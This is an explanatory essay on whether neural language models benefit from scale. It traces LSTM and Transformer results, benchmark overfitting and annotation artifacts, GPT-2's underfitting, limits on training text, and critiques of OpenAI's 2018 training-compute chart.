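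During training the whole text is known, so the computer can calculate all the positions in a layer at once. The calculation ignores word order, so the network adds information about position to each token's vector. However, the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. Doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the number of pairs from about 500,000 to about 2 million, while an LSTM's computation only doubles.

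In 2017, the Transformer set a record in machine translation after as little as twelve hours of training on eight graphics processors. OpenAI built GPT-1 on it the following year. But in 2017, most research on language modelling was still about LSTMs.

### Penn Treebank

The standard test was Penn Treebank, a set of Wall Street Journal articles with about 900,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) lists early perplexities of 141 for a method that counts five-word sequences and 123.2 for a recurrent network. By 2016, the best published perplexity was in the low sixties, and new recurrent designs seemed to account for much of the recent improvement.

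In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested whether the improvements came from the new designs. They compared a plain LSTM with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which an automated search had found. They used a program to search for each design's best training settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising the data). Each network had about 24 million parameters.

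| Design | Published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (2016) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (2016) | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 is larger than chance would produce, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is small but probably real. They could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the inventors of the newer designs had tuned them well and nobody had done the same for the LSTM.

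The improvement in perplexity from 78.4 to 58.3 came from better ways of training on a small dataset. Using the same word vectors for input and output lowered perplexity by about 5 points, and an improved form of dropout lowered it by about 6. Making the model larger helped very little. The best LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 59.6, against 58.3 for the best one with 24 million. Multiplying the parameters by 2.4 reduced the loss by 0.02 nats, while the changes in training since 2014 had reduced it by 0.30.

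Other groups lowered the record in the same year, also without larger networks. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, reached 57.3 by randomly removing recurrent connections during training and changing the optimisation method. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, reached 54.4 with 22 million parameters, and 47.7 when they let the network keep adjusting its parameters while processing the test text.

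Yang and colleagues thought they had found a flaw in the last step, where the network turns its output into probabilities. If the output is a list of a few hundred numbers, all the network's predictions are built from a few hundred basic patterns, which may be too few for a vocabulary of up to 100,000 words. A longer list would allow more patterns, but they and others found that using more than several hundred numbers did not help, because the extra parameters caused overfitting, meaning the network learned accidents of the training text. Yang and colleagues instead averaged several sets of predictions, which allows more patterns with few extra parameters.

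Overfitting explains most of the flatness on this test. Penn Treebank's training text has fewer than a million words, so a network with 24 million parameters has about 26 parameters per word. Anyone who concluded in 2017 that bigger language models were no better had read the results correctly, but the results only covered models trained on this small text.

### A thousand times more text

Evidence from a larger dataset already existed. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, had released a test with almost a billion words of training text. Counting five-word sequences gave a perplexity of 67.6 on it, and their best combination of methods brought that down by 35%. (Perplexities on different tests are not comparable, since the texts and vocabularies differ.)

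Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google trained LSTMs of several sizes on this text in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (February 2016). In the table, the units are the numbers in the LSTM's memory, and the output size is the length of the shorter list of numbers it passes on.

| Layers | Units per layer | Output size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 54.1 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 512 | 48.2 |
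| 1 | 2,048 | 512 | 43.7 |
| 1 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 32.2 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 30.6 |

The first two doublings each cut the loss by about 0.1 nats, five times the reduction Melis and colleagues got on Penn Treebank from 2.4 times the parameters. The total parameter count stayed near 820 million across these three rows because nearly all the parameters encoded the vocabulary of 793,471 words, so the gain came from the recurrent part. A version of the largest network that built its word vectors from spelling reached a perplexity of 30.0, compared with the previous single-model record of 51.3. An average of several models reached 23.7.

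Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote that "unsurprisingly, size matters", and their best models were the largest that would fit in GPU memory. They also warned that many ideas work on small datasets but fail on larger ones, and that overfitting was the main characteristic of Penn Treebank but not of language modelling in general. Overfitting still occurred with a billion words of training data. Without dropout, the single-layer network with 8,192 units had a perplexity of 37.9 instead of 32.2, so enlarging the network from 2,048 units without using dropout would have produced only about half of the gain.

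Two years before Piekniewski predicted an AI winter, a published experiment had shown language models improving steadily with size. It had less influence than one might expect, perhaps because it needed so much computing power. The best results took three weeks on 32 graphics processors, while a small university group could run experiments on Penn Treebank.

The billion-word test also couldn't measure how well a model used long context. Chelba and colleagues had shuffled its sentences, so nothing before the current sentence could help predict the next word. Newspaper sentences average about 20 words, and an LSTM remembers well over that distance. Penn Treebank kept its articles in order but was too small for large networks to benefit from their size. Neither test could show how a large network performs when it has both enough data and a long text to read.

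### How much an LSTM remembers

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much of the earlier text an LSTM uses. They trained LSTMs designed by Merity and colleagues on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with 2.1 million training words. They then altered the text before each word the network had to predict.

Removing all but the most recent 150 words on Penn Treebank, or 250 on WikiText-2, raised the LSTM's perplexity by only 1%, so it got almost nothing from words further back than about 200. Shuffling everything beyond the last 50 words made no difference, but replacing those words with random ones did. The LSTM had therefore retained the rough topic of the more distant text but not the order of its words.

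Khandelwal and colleagues then varied the number of layers, the size of the state and other settings. This changed the perplexity but not how it depended on context length.

More distant words did contain useful information. Merity and colleagues had lowered their model's perplexity from 57.3 to 52.8 by adding a cache, a separate store of recent words that the network can copy from. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the LSTM could reproduce nearby words on its own but relied heavily on the cache for words further back.

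These networks had seen at most 2.1 million words, which may be too few to learn how distant words matter. Working at OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) removed that doubt in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text, about 23 billion tokens, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared the two designs separately at different positions in the passage.

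LSTMs did as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens early in the context. On later tokens the LSTMs levelled off, while the Transformers kept benefiting from the longer context. One would expect this pattern if the LSTMs' fixed-size memory was the problem. A shortage of data cannot explain it, because the training text was about 25,000 times as large as Penn Treebank. The pattern also means that the Transformers' advantage depends on the length of the test passages, and might almost disappear on isolated sentences.

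### A gap that grows with compute

Kaplan and colleagues matched the two designs by number of parameters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, matched them by training compute. At MIT, they trained a series of small LSTMs and Transformers, with up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They estimated the irreducible loss at 1.9 nats, subtracted it, and fitted a power law to what was left:

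- LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7·C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

The exponents look similar, but halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with the LSTM. A sceptic who had carefully measured LSTMs in 2018 and extrapolated the trend would have made a gloomy forecast, which would probably have been right for LSTMs.

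Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3 nats, which is very poor, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. With these exponents, the ratio nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the ratio at about 77 for the training runs of 2017, and at 352 for a Transformer trained with 2020 methods on 2023 levels of compute.

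*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier treated the Transformer's advantage as a fixed multiplier of about 7, or a fifth of all the gains from better algorithms over nine years. It noted that this could be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it did.

Replacing the LSTM changed the slope of the scaling curve, but most improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any size. Removing four of them from a modern Transformer lowered its exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089.

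The figure of 352 is much less certain than 7.9 and 29. It extends lines fitted to tiny models over several orders of magnitude, so a small error in a slope can change the result greatly. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain from all the methods they considered at 3,360 times, but changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves that total to between 485 and 35,860. They also had little published guidance on how to tune LSTMs at different sizes, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

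The test favored the LSTM in two ways, though. The passages were only 128 tokens each, so the network rarely had to retain information for long. Counting operations also leaves out the time an LSTM loses by working through a text in order.

### Whether recurrence was at fault

The LSTM's shallower slope could be due to its recurrence, which compresses the past into a state of fixed size, or to the particular way it updates that state. Hochreiter's group in Linz has since revised the update rule but kept a fixed-size state.

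In the revised design, called xLSTM, the gates no longer depend on the network's output at the previous word. That dependence forced the old LSTM to work in order, whereas xLSTM can process many positions of a training text at once. Its memory is a square table of numbers instead of a single list, so it holds far more. The network writes to this table with keys and values and reads from it with queries, much as in a Transformer. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

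In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues compared this design with a standard Transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens, mostly in passages of 8,192 tokens. xLSTM had lower loss than the Transformer for the same training compute, across a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

Their explanation is mainly about how much compute each design uses. The best models of both designs fall close to a single line when their performance is plotted against the number of parameters, so an xLSTM is about as good as a Transformer of the same size. But the xLSTM uses less compute to relate words to each other, which leaves more for additional parameters, and this saving grows with the length of the text. At a fixed compute budget, the best size for a Transformer shrinks markedly as passages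 get longer, while the best size for an xLSTM hardly changes.

So a fixed-size state does not by itself prevent a language model from benefiting from scale. The old LSTM's small memory and word-by-word training are more likely reasons that it stopped gaining from scale. Beck and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, since they developed xLSTM and several of them work at NXAI, a company that builds on it. They also trained both designs with settings derived from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have put the Transformer at a disadvantage.

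The evidence is also limited to average loss and includes no practical tasks. Recalling one exact name from 5,000 tokens earlier should be among the hardest tasks for a fixed-size memory, but such cases are too rare to change the average much.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

When two methods have different slopes, the one that does better at a small scale can fall behind at a large scale. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found this at Amazon in networks trained to predict the next moments of recorded speech. The LSTM was better among small models, but its reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.167, compared with 0.197 for the Transformer. Halving that loss took 64 times as much compute for the LSTM and 34 times as much for the Transformer. They projected that the Transformer would overtake the LSTM as the models grew. A team that tested only small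 models would therefore have chosen the LSTM. A team with only ImageNet's photographs would have made a similar mistake and rejected the Vision Transformer.

This is a problem for research because most people choose between methods by running small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even make results worse at the sizes a laboratory can afford to test and still improve them at a larger size. Limits on compute would then slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use. A flat curve from a small laboratory may therefore come from a method chosen because it does well when compute is scarce.

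Scale-dependent methods can also make progress in algorithms look faster than it is. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network run on each token. In the example, the design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. If a company adopts it while its runs are small and calculates the saving years later, when they are large, it will credit the whole factor of 4 to the invention, even though much of it came from the additional compute.

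The choice of baseline can mislead in the same way. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but shows no annual gain relative to ordinary Transformers because the saving stays at a factor of 2.

Davidson's remedy is to test new methods at the old amount of compute. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the efficiency gain appears to be about 3.3. To apply the remedy, the company also runs the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, the gain without additional compute is 2.5.

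The distinction matters to Davidson because he wants to know whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress while the supply of chips stayed almost constant. In that case, gains that depend on ever larger training runs would mostly disappear. He expects the correction to be small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much. He is guessing about their internal practice, and he asks them to publish the measurements that would settle it.

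## Language understanding: small labelled datasets and the move to web text

A language model needs no labels, because the text itself contains the next word. Most other research on language in 2017 dealt with tasks for which people had to supply the answers, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. The standard method was to build a separate network for each task and train it on that task's labelled examples. Here too, larger networks often improved results only slightly, again mainly because data was scarce.

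*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, April 2018) combined nine of these tasks into one test, also called GLUE. The overall score is the average of the task scores. The tasks' training sets ranged from 634 to 393,000 examples.

### Overfitting on a few thousand labels

Several GLUE tasks are forms of natural language inference, in which a program reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether it makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true. One set, RTE, has 2,500 training pairs with yes-or-no labels, so its labels hold at most 2,500 bits. The largest, MultiNLI, has 393,000 pairs with three possible labels (true, false or undetermined), so its labels hold at most about 620,000 bits, or 78 kilobytes.

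A network with tens of millions of parameters can memorise all these answers. Its error on the training examples is then close to zero, so training has almost nothing left to correct, even if the network still does badly on new sentences. Making the network larger only makes memorising easier.

Wang and colleagues recorded an example without drawing much attention to it. Their basic LSTM, trained separately on each task, averaged 63.9 on GLUE. They then enlarged it with a second LSTM and an attention mechanism that compares the words of the two sentences. The average was still 63.9, but the results on individual tasks had changed:

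| Task | Training examples | Basic LSTM | Enlarged network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (inference) | 393,000 | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 364,000 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| QNLI (finding answers) | 105,000 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 7,000 | 66.0 | 59.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | 52.8 | 51.9 |

The enlarged network did better on the three tasks with more than 100,000 examples and worse on the three with fewer than 10,000. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but overfitting would produce this pattern. The average alone would have made the extra capacity look worthless.

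### Scores that flattered the programs

The best-known reading test, SQuAD, has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer is always a phrase in the paragraph. Programs are scored on exact matches with the reference answer and on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Humans scored 82.3 on exact matches and 91.2 on F1. Programs passed the human score for exact matches in early 2018, and by December the leading program had passed both human scores, with 86.0 and 91.7.

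But small changes to the paragraphs could still make such programs answer wrongly. Jia and Liang showed this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), which Gary Marcus had cited. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A program correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean after they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

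The fall in mean F1 from 75 to 36 that Marcus quoted is a worst case, because Jia and Liang tried up to five distracting sentences per question and kept the most damaging one. With one sentence chosen at random, the same sixteen programs averaged about 47, while human readers dropped only from 92.6 to 89.2. The programs had evidently learned to look for a phrase of the right type near words from the question, which was usually enough to answer SQuAD questions.

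In natural language inference, a classifier could label many examples correctly without using the premise. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the two largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, by reading a premise and writing one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple word-counting classifier trained on the hypotheses alone got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

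The workers had left clues by taking shortcuts. To write a false sentence, they often added "no" or "nobody", or said someone was sleeping. To write a true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or said the scene was outdoors. To write an undetermined one, they invented a purpose, such as running "to catch a stick". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in inference data written by language models.

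Gururangan and colleagues then split the tests into examples that their classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading programs scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its success, and the gap supports that conclusion. However, the hard part consists of the classifier's mistakes, so a program that relied only on the same clues would have scored close to zero on it. The leading programs must also have been using the premise.

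Gary Marcus was therefore right that high scores could hide a lack of understanding, but more varied data can fix some of these failures. *Power in Numbers* (Ariel Marcus, 2024) repeated the distraction test on ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, and the model's F1 fell from 83.9 to 29.2. After further training on examples with four or five distracting sentences each, it scored above 70 on most versions of the test. Training with only one distracting sentence per example had not generalised well. These results cover a single kind of distraction, so the model may still be vulnerable to others.

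### Scores that made the field look stuck

Low scores could mislead as well. The best baseline in the GLUE paper averaged 70.0, and Wang and colleagues wrote that solving the test was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". On WNLI, the task with 634 training examples, no program beat the 65.1% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Some researchers decided the task must be broken. By mid-2019, programs had reached 90.4% on it with the help of automatically generated training examples.

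Models took about fifteen months to beat GLUE as a whole. They improved because researchers stopped training each network from scratch on labelled examples. Instead, they first pretrained it as a language model on ordinary text, then adapted it to each task.

ELMo, from early 2018, used two LSTM language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, trained on the billion-word benchmark. For each word in a sentence, it produced a vector that depended on the surrounding words, so "bank" got different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". Researchers then fed these vectors into a separate network for each task, which still had to be trained on that task's labels. ULMFiT, published the same year by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, went further by fine-tuning the pretrained LSTM itself to classify texts, so very few parameters had to be learned from the labels alone.

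GPT-1 did this with a Transformer and applied it to many more tasks. The table shows how the leading models grew from there.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | 117 million | 800 million words from books | 72.8 |
| BERT, large version (October 2018) | 340 million | 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia | 80.5 |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages | not tested |

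*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues), the GPT-1 paper, measured the effects of pretraining and architecture separately. With pretraining, GPT-1 averaged 74.7 on eight tasks. The same Transformer trained only on the labelled examples averaged 59.9, and a pretrained LSTM averaged 69.1. Pretraining therefore added 14.8 points, and using a Transformer instead of an LSTM added 5.6. A team that trained a Transformer only on labelled examples would have found it worse than a pretrained LSTM.

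Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) hid 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained BERT to restore them using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-1 could use only the words before. A smaller BERT, about the size of GPT-1, averaged 79.6 on the GLUE tasks without WNLI, compared with 75.1 for GPT-1 and 82.1 for the large BERT. So most of the large BERT's improvement over GPT-1 came from the new training objective and the additional text, and the rest came from size.

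Devlin and colleagues also tested whether larger models help when labels are scarce. Earlier work had suggested that they might not. One group found that enlarging a pretrained LSTM's hidden layer from 200 to 600 units helped but that a further increase to 1,000 did not, and another got mixed results from doubling the number of layers. BERT's accuracy kept rising with model size. On the paraphrase task, which had about 3,600 labelled examples, it rose from 79.8% for a 3-layer model to 86.7% for a 12-layer one and 87.8% for the 24-layer one. The earlier groups had used their pretrained networks only to supply features to a second network. Devlin and colleagues suggested that larger models keep helping when the whole model is fine-tuned, because very few parameters then start from random values.

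### How few labels BERT needed

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, tested BERT on GLUE after fine-tuning it on fewer labels. (The title refers to the researchers' habit of naming models after Sesame Street characters.)

| Labelled examples per task, at most | BERT's GLUE score |
|---|---|
| 500 | 68.5 |
| 1,000 | 70.7 |
| 5,000 | 75.8 |
| all available | 80.5 |

They took this as evidence of a weakness, because BERT did much worse with few examples, while their human annotators had managed with 20. But pretraining let BERT do about as well as the best system of April 2018 with about 99% fewer labels. BERT used at most 1,000 labels per task, or fewer than 9,000 in all, while the earlier system had used some 950,000.

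Nangia and Bowman also supplied the human score for GLUE, 87.1. They gave crowd workers short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items. As of 24 May 2019, the best program scored 83.9. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that another program had reached 88.4 by early July.

This human score was too low to serve as a ceiling on performance. On the duplicate-question task, BERT beat the workers by about 9 points of accuracy, probably because the labels followed conventions that BERT could learn from 364,000 examples but the workers could not infer from 20. Counting only the items on which all five workers agreed widened BERT's overall deficit from 6.6 points to 10.2. On a set of sentence pairs that experts wrote to test particular points of logic and grammar, the programs of mid-2019 scored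 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while human experts scored 0.80.

SuperGLUE was a harder replacement for GLUE, built from tasks on which BERT was still well behind people. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that by March 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa model had scored 90.3, passing the human baseline of 89.8.

### Why GPT-2 still underfitted its data

With GPT-2, OpenAI dropped the labelled examples altogether. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) suspected that training on one task from one kind of text was a major reason why programs generalised so poorly. They reasoned that a varied enough collection of web pages would contain natural examples of many tasks, such as a sentence followed by its French translation, and that a good enough language model would learn the tasks because doing so would help it predict the text.

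They collected the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, net of downvotes, and trained models of 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters on them. They reported that all four "still underfit" the data, which is the opposite of overfitting. They had two pieces of evidence:

- The models' error on text they had not seen was still falling when training stopped.
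- The error on the training text was close to the error on unseen text, and both fell together as the models grew.

A model that memorises its training text does much better on that text than on new text. These models did not, so most of their reducible error came from patterns they had not yet learned. A larger model or a longer training run should therefore reduce the error without new data.

When Melis and colleagues trained LSTMs on Penn Treebank's small training set, multiplying the parameters by 2.4 reduced the loss by only 0.02 nats. The GPT-2 models were tested on the same benchmark without training on Penn Treebank. Their perplexity fell from 65.9 for the smallest model to 47.3, 40.3 and 35.8 for the largest, below the previous record of 46.5. The loss fell by 0.61 nats in total for 13 times the parameters, or about 0.2 nats for each factor of 2.4. The same increase in size reduced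 the loss about ten times as much because the GPT-2 models were learning from far more text.

GPT-2's practical abilities were still modest. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) argued that such tasks are part of language modelling and that performance should "increase further with more compute and data". The underfitting was good evidence that the loss would keep falling, but it didn't show how fast it would fall or how much any particular skill would improve.

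### How much text is left

Models will stop underfitting if they and their training runs keep growing while the stock of text does not. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues have estimated that stock, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* summarises the projections as showing that high-quality human text will be largely used up "within a few years". *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year and pretraining compute grows fourfold. If both rates lasted five years, compute would grow about a thousandfold and text by 16%. Compute is best used when model size and data grow about equally, so fourfold growth in compute would double the amount of text needed each year.

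An obvious response to the shortage is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes through the data were almost as good as new text. After that, the gains from more compute shrank quickly, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts. With demand for text doubling every year, four passes postpone the shortage by only two years.

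Kim and colleagues examined what happens beyond that point. They used only 200 million tokens, less text than GPT-1 had, and assumed unlimited compute. With the usual settings, too many passes made the loss rise again, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff's formula cannot represent this, because in it more passes can only lower the loss. When fitting the formula, his group had left out most of the runs that overfitted.

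The remedy was mostly stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the standard amount. With that change, the loss fell steadily with size again:

L = 0.05·N^(−1.02) + 3.43

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives a loss of 3.60 nats for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.47 for one with 1.4 billion, and no model of any size could get below 3.43. This is a real plateau as long as the data and the method are fixed.

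Changing the method can lower this limit, however. Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their predictions. Averaging three models was enough to get below 3.43, the limit for a single model of infinite size. They estimated that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best combination of methods. They also trained a single small model to imitate eight averaged ones, which kept 83% of the benefit, so the final model need not take much compute to run.

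These estimates extrapolate from only four model sizes and from a dataset thousands of times smaller than those of leading models. Kim and colleagues expect the savings to persist with more data, but they base this on another extrapolation. In an experiment closer to current practice, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and 4 billion tokens used repeatedly with averaging gave better results than 73 billion used in the ordinary way.

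Research on this problem has grown quickly in 2026, but most of it is still small-scale. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which tested up to 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens, found that the number of examples processed per training step also makes a material difference. It also reported that the best settings can require so many sequential steps that training would take impractically long. Another approach is to vary the task on each pass. Diffusion language models do this by learning to restore randomly hidden words, somewhat as BERT did, with different words hidden each time. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that they overfit repeated data markedly less than models that predict only the next word.

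### Better data and better models since 2019

The text itself can also improve. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much this has contributed to progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from a copy of GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages to UltraFineWeb, which uses trained classifiers to select useful pages. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

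At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These are efficiency gains of about 51% a year from data and 24% a year from models. The two gains were largely independent, since the sum of one effect for the data and one for the model explained 88% of the variation in scores.

GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as these runs, and Patel and Han give two reasons why the ratio might be different at larger scales. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully selected text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Much research on models has also gone into making very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. Gundlach and colleagues'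 finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute also suggests that the ratio may change with scale, though the Transformer itself is not part of this comparison because GPT-2 already used it.

The choice of tests may also overstate the contribution of data. Some of the newer collections were filtered to improve benchmark scores, possibly on tests much like these ten, so part of the factor of 12 could come from text that suits the tests.

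The result also mainly concerns the quality of text rather than its quantity. At about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, 10^19 operations can train a model of roughly 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection already had about 9 billion tokens, so Patel and Han's models would hardly have run short of text in any year, though the largest models might. They did not test whether AI-generated text can make up the difference, and they warn that if it cannot, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall.

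## OpenAI's 2018 chart of training compute

Piekniewski's main evidence that deep learning does not scale was a chart that OpenAI had published earlier that month to make nearly the opposite point. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of fifteen well-known systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to the board-game systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Doubling every two years, the usual form of Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

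The chart plots training compute against date and doesn't show how well the systems performed. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that in many areas more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but they gave no measurements of this. Any conclusion about whether or not the added compute was producing much improvement therefore had to rely on results from elsewhere.

### How OpenAI estimated compute

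Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail for an estimate. The chart therefore follows the heaviest users, and most research used far less. They had two methods, which AlexNet illustrates:

1. Count the operations. AlexNet needs 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs for each photograph, or 1.5 billion operations. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, so training needs three times that number. AlexNet went through 1.2 million photographs 90 times, which comes to about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.
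2. Multiply the hardware by the time. AlexNet's two graphics cards could each perform 1.58 trillion operations a second and ran for five to six days. Assuming that they achieved a third of their maximum speed, the total is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to show a 300,000-fold rise. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. The table lists that figure alongside some of OpenAI's estimates.

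| System | Task | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | images | 0.0058 | 1 |
| VGG | images | 0.098 | 17 |
| ResNet | images | 0.117 | 20 |
| Xception | images | 5.0 | 860 |
| Neural architecture search | designing networks | 22 | 3,800 |
| Neural machine translation | translation | 79 | 14,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 1,860 | 320,000 |

The translation figure is the least certain. The hardware and training time imply about 2.5 petaflop/s-days for the research version. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied this by about 30, because the production system was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times.

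Faster chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The trend could therefore end if training runs could not use more chips or if nobody could afford them. Amodei and Hernandez saw both limits, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

### Piekniewski's reading

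Piekniewski supplied the missing results, arguing that image classifiers had "pretty much saturated" at about 100 times AlexNet's compute. By OpenAI's estimates, VGG and ResNet used about 20 times as much compute as AlexNet and Xception about 860 times, so 100 is a fair round number. The estimates also strengthen his case, because Xception used about 40 times as much compute as ResNet and, by his account, was only slightly better on ImageNet. He was nearly right about networks trained on ImageNet's own photographs, although the test itself had little room left for improvement.

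He also pointed out that the three latest systems on the chart all played games, and that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used much of their compute to generate their own training data. That works only when a computer can simulate the task. This was a good objection to OpenAI's headline number, because without the game-playing systems the rise since 2012 shrinks from 300,000-fold to about 14,000-fold. The largest remaining system is the translation system, whose estimate includes the uncertain factor of 30. A 14,000-fold rise is still far more than Moore's law would have given.

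His most important claim was that additional compute helps little "without order of magnitude more data samples", which in practice only simulated games could provide. He was largely right about the need for more data. In its 2022 Chinchilla experiments, DeepMind found that a language model's training text should grow along with its size, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times the text.

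The second half was wrong, and OpenAI's estimates included a counterexample. The production translator had learned from at least 100 times as much real text as the research version. In the same month, Facebook's researchers reported training on billions of Instagram photographs. The web also held far more text than any language model had used.

Piekniewski was also right that nobody could simply enlarge AlexNet and expect proportionally better results, and that researchers had to change the architecture. The architecture that mattered most, the Transformer, was not on OpenAI's chart. An appendix to the post listed the first Transformer among important results that had needed little compute. It had used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than VGG. Because the chart covered the largest runs, readers could not have used it to identify the design that would make later scaling worthwhile.

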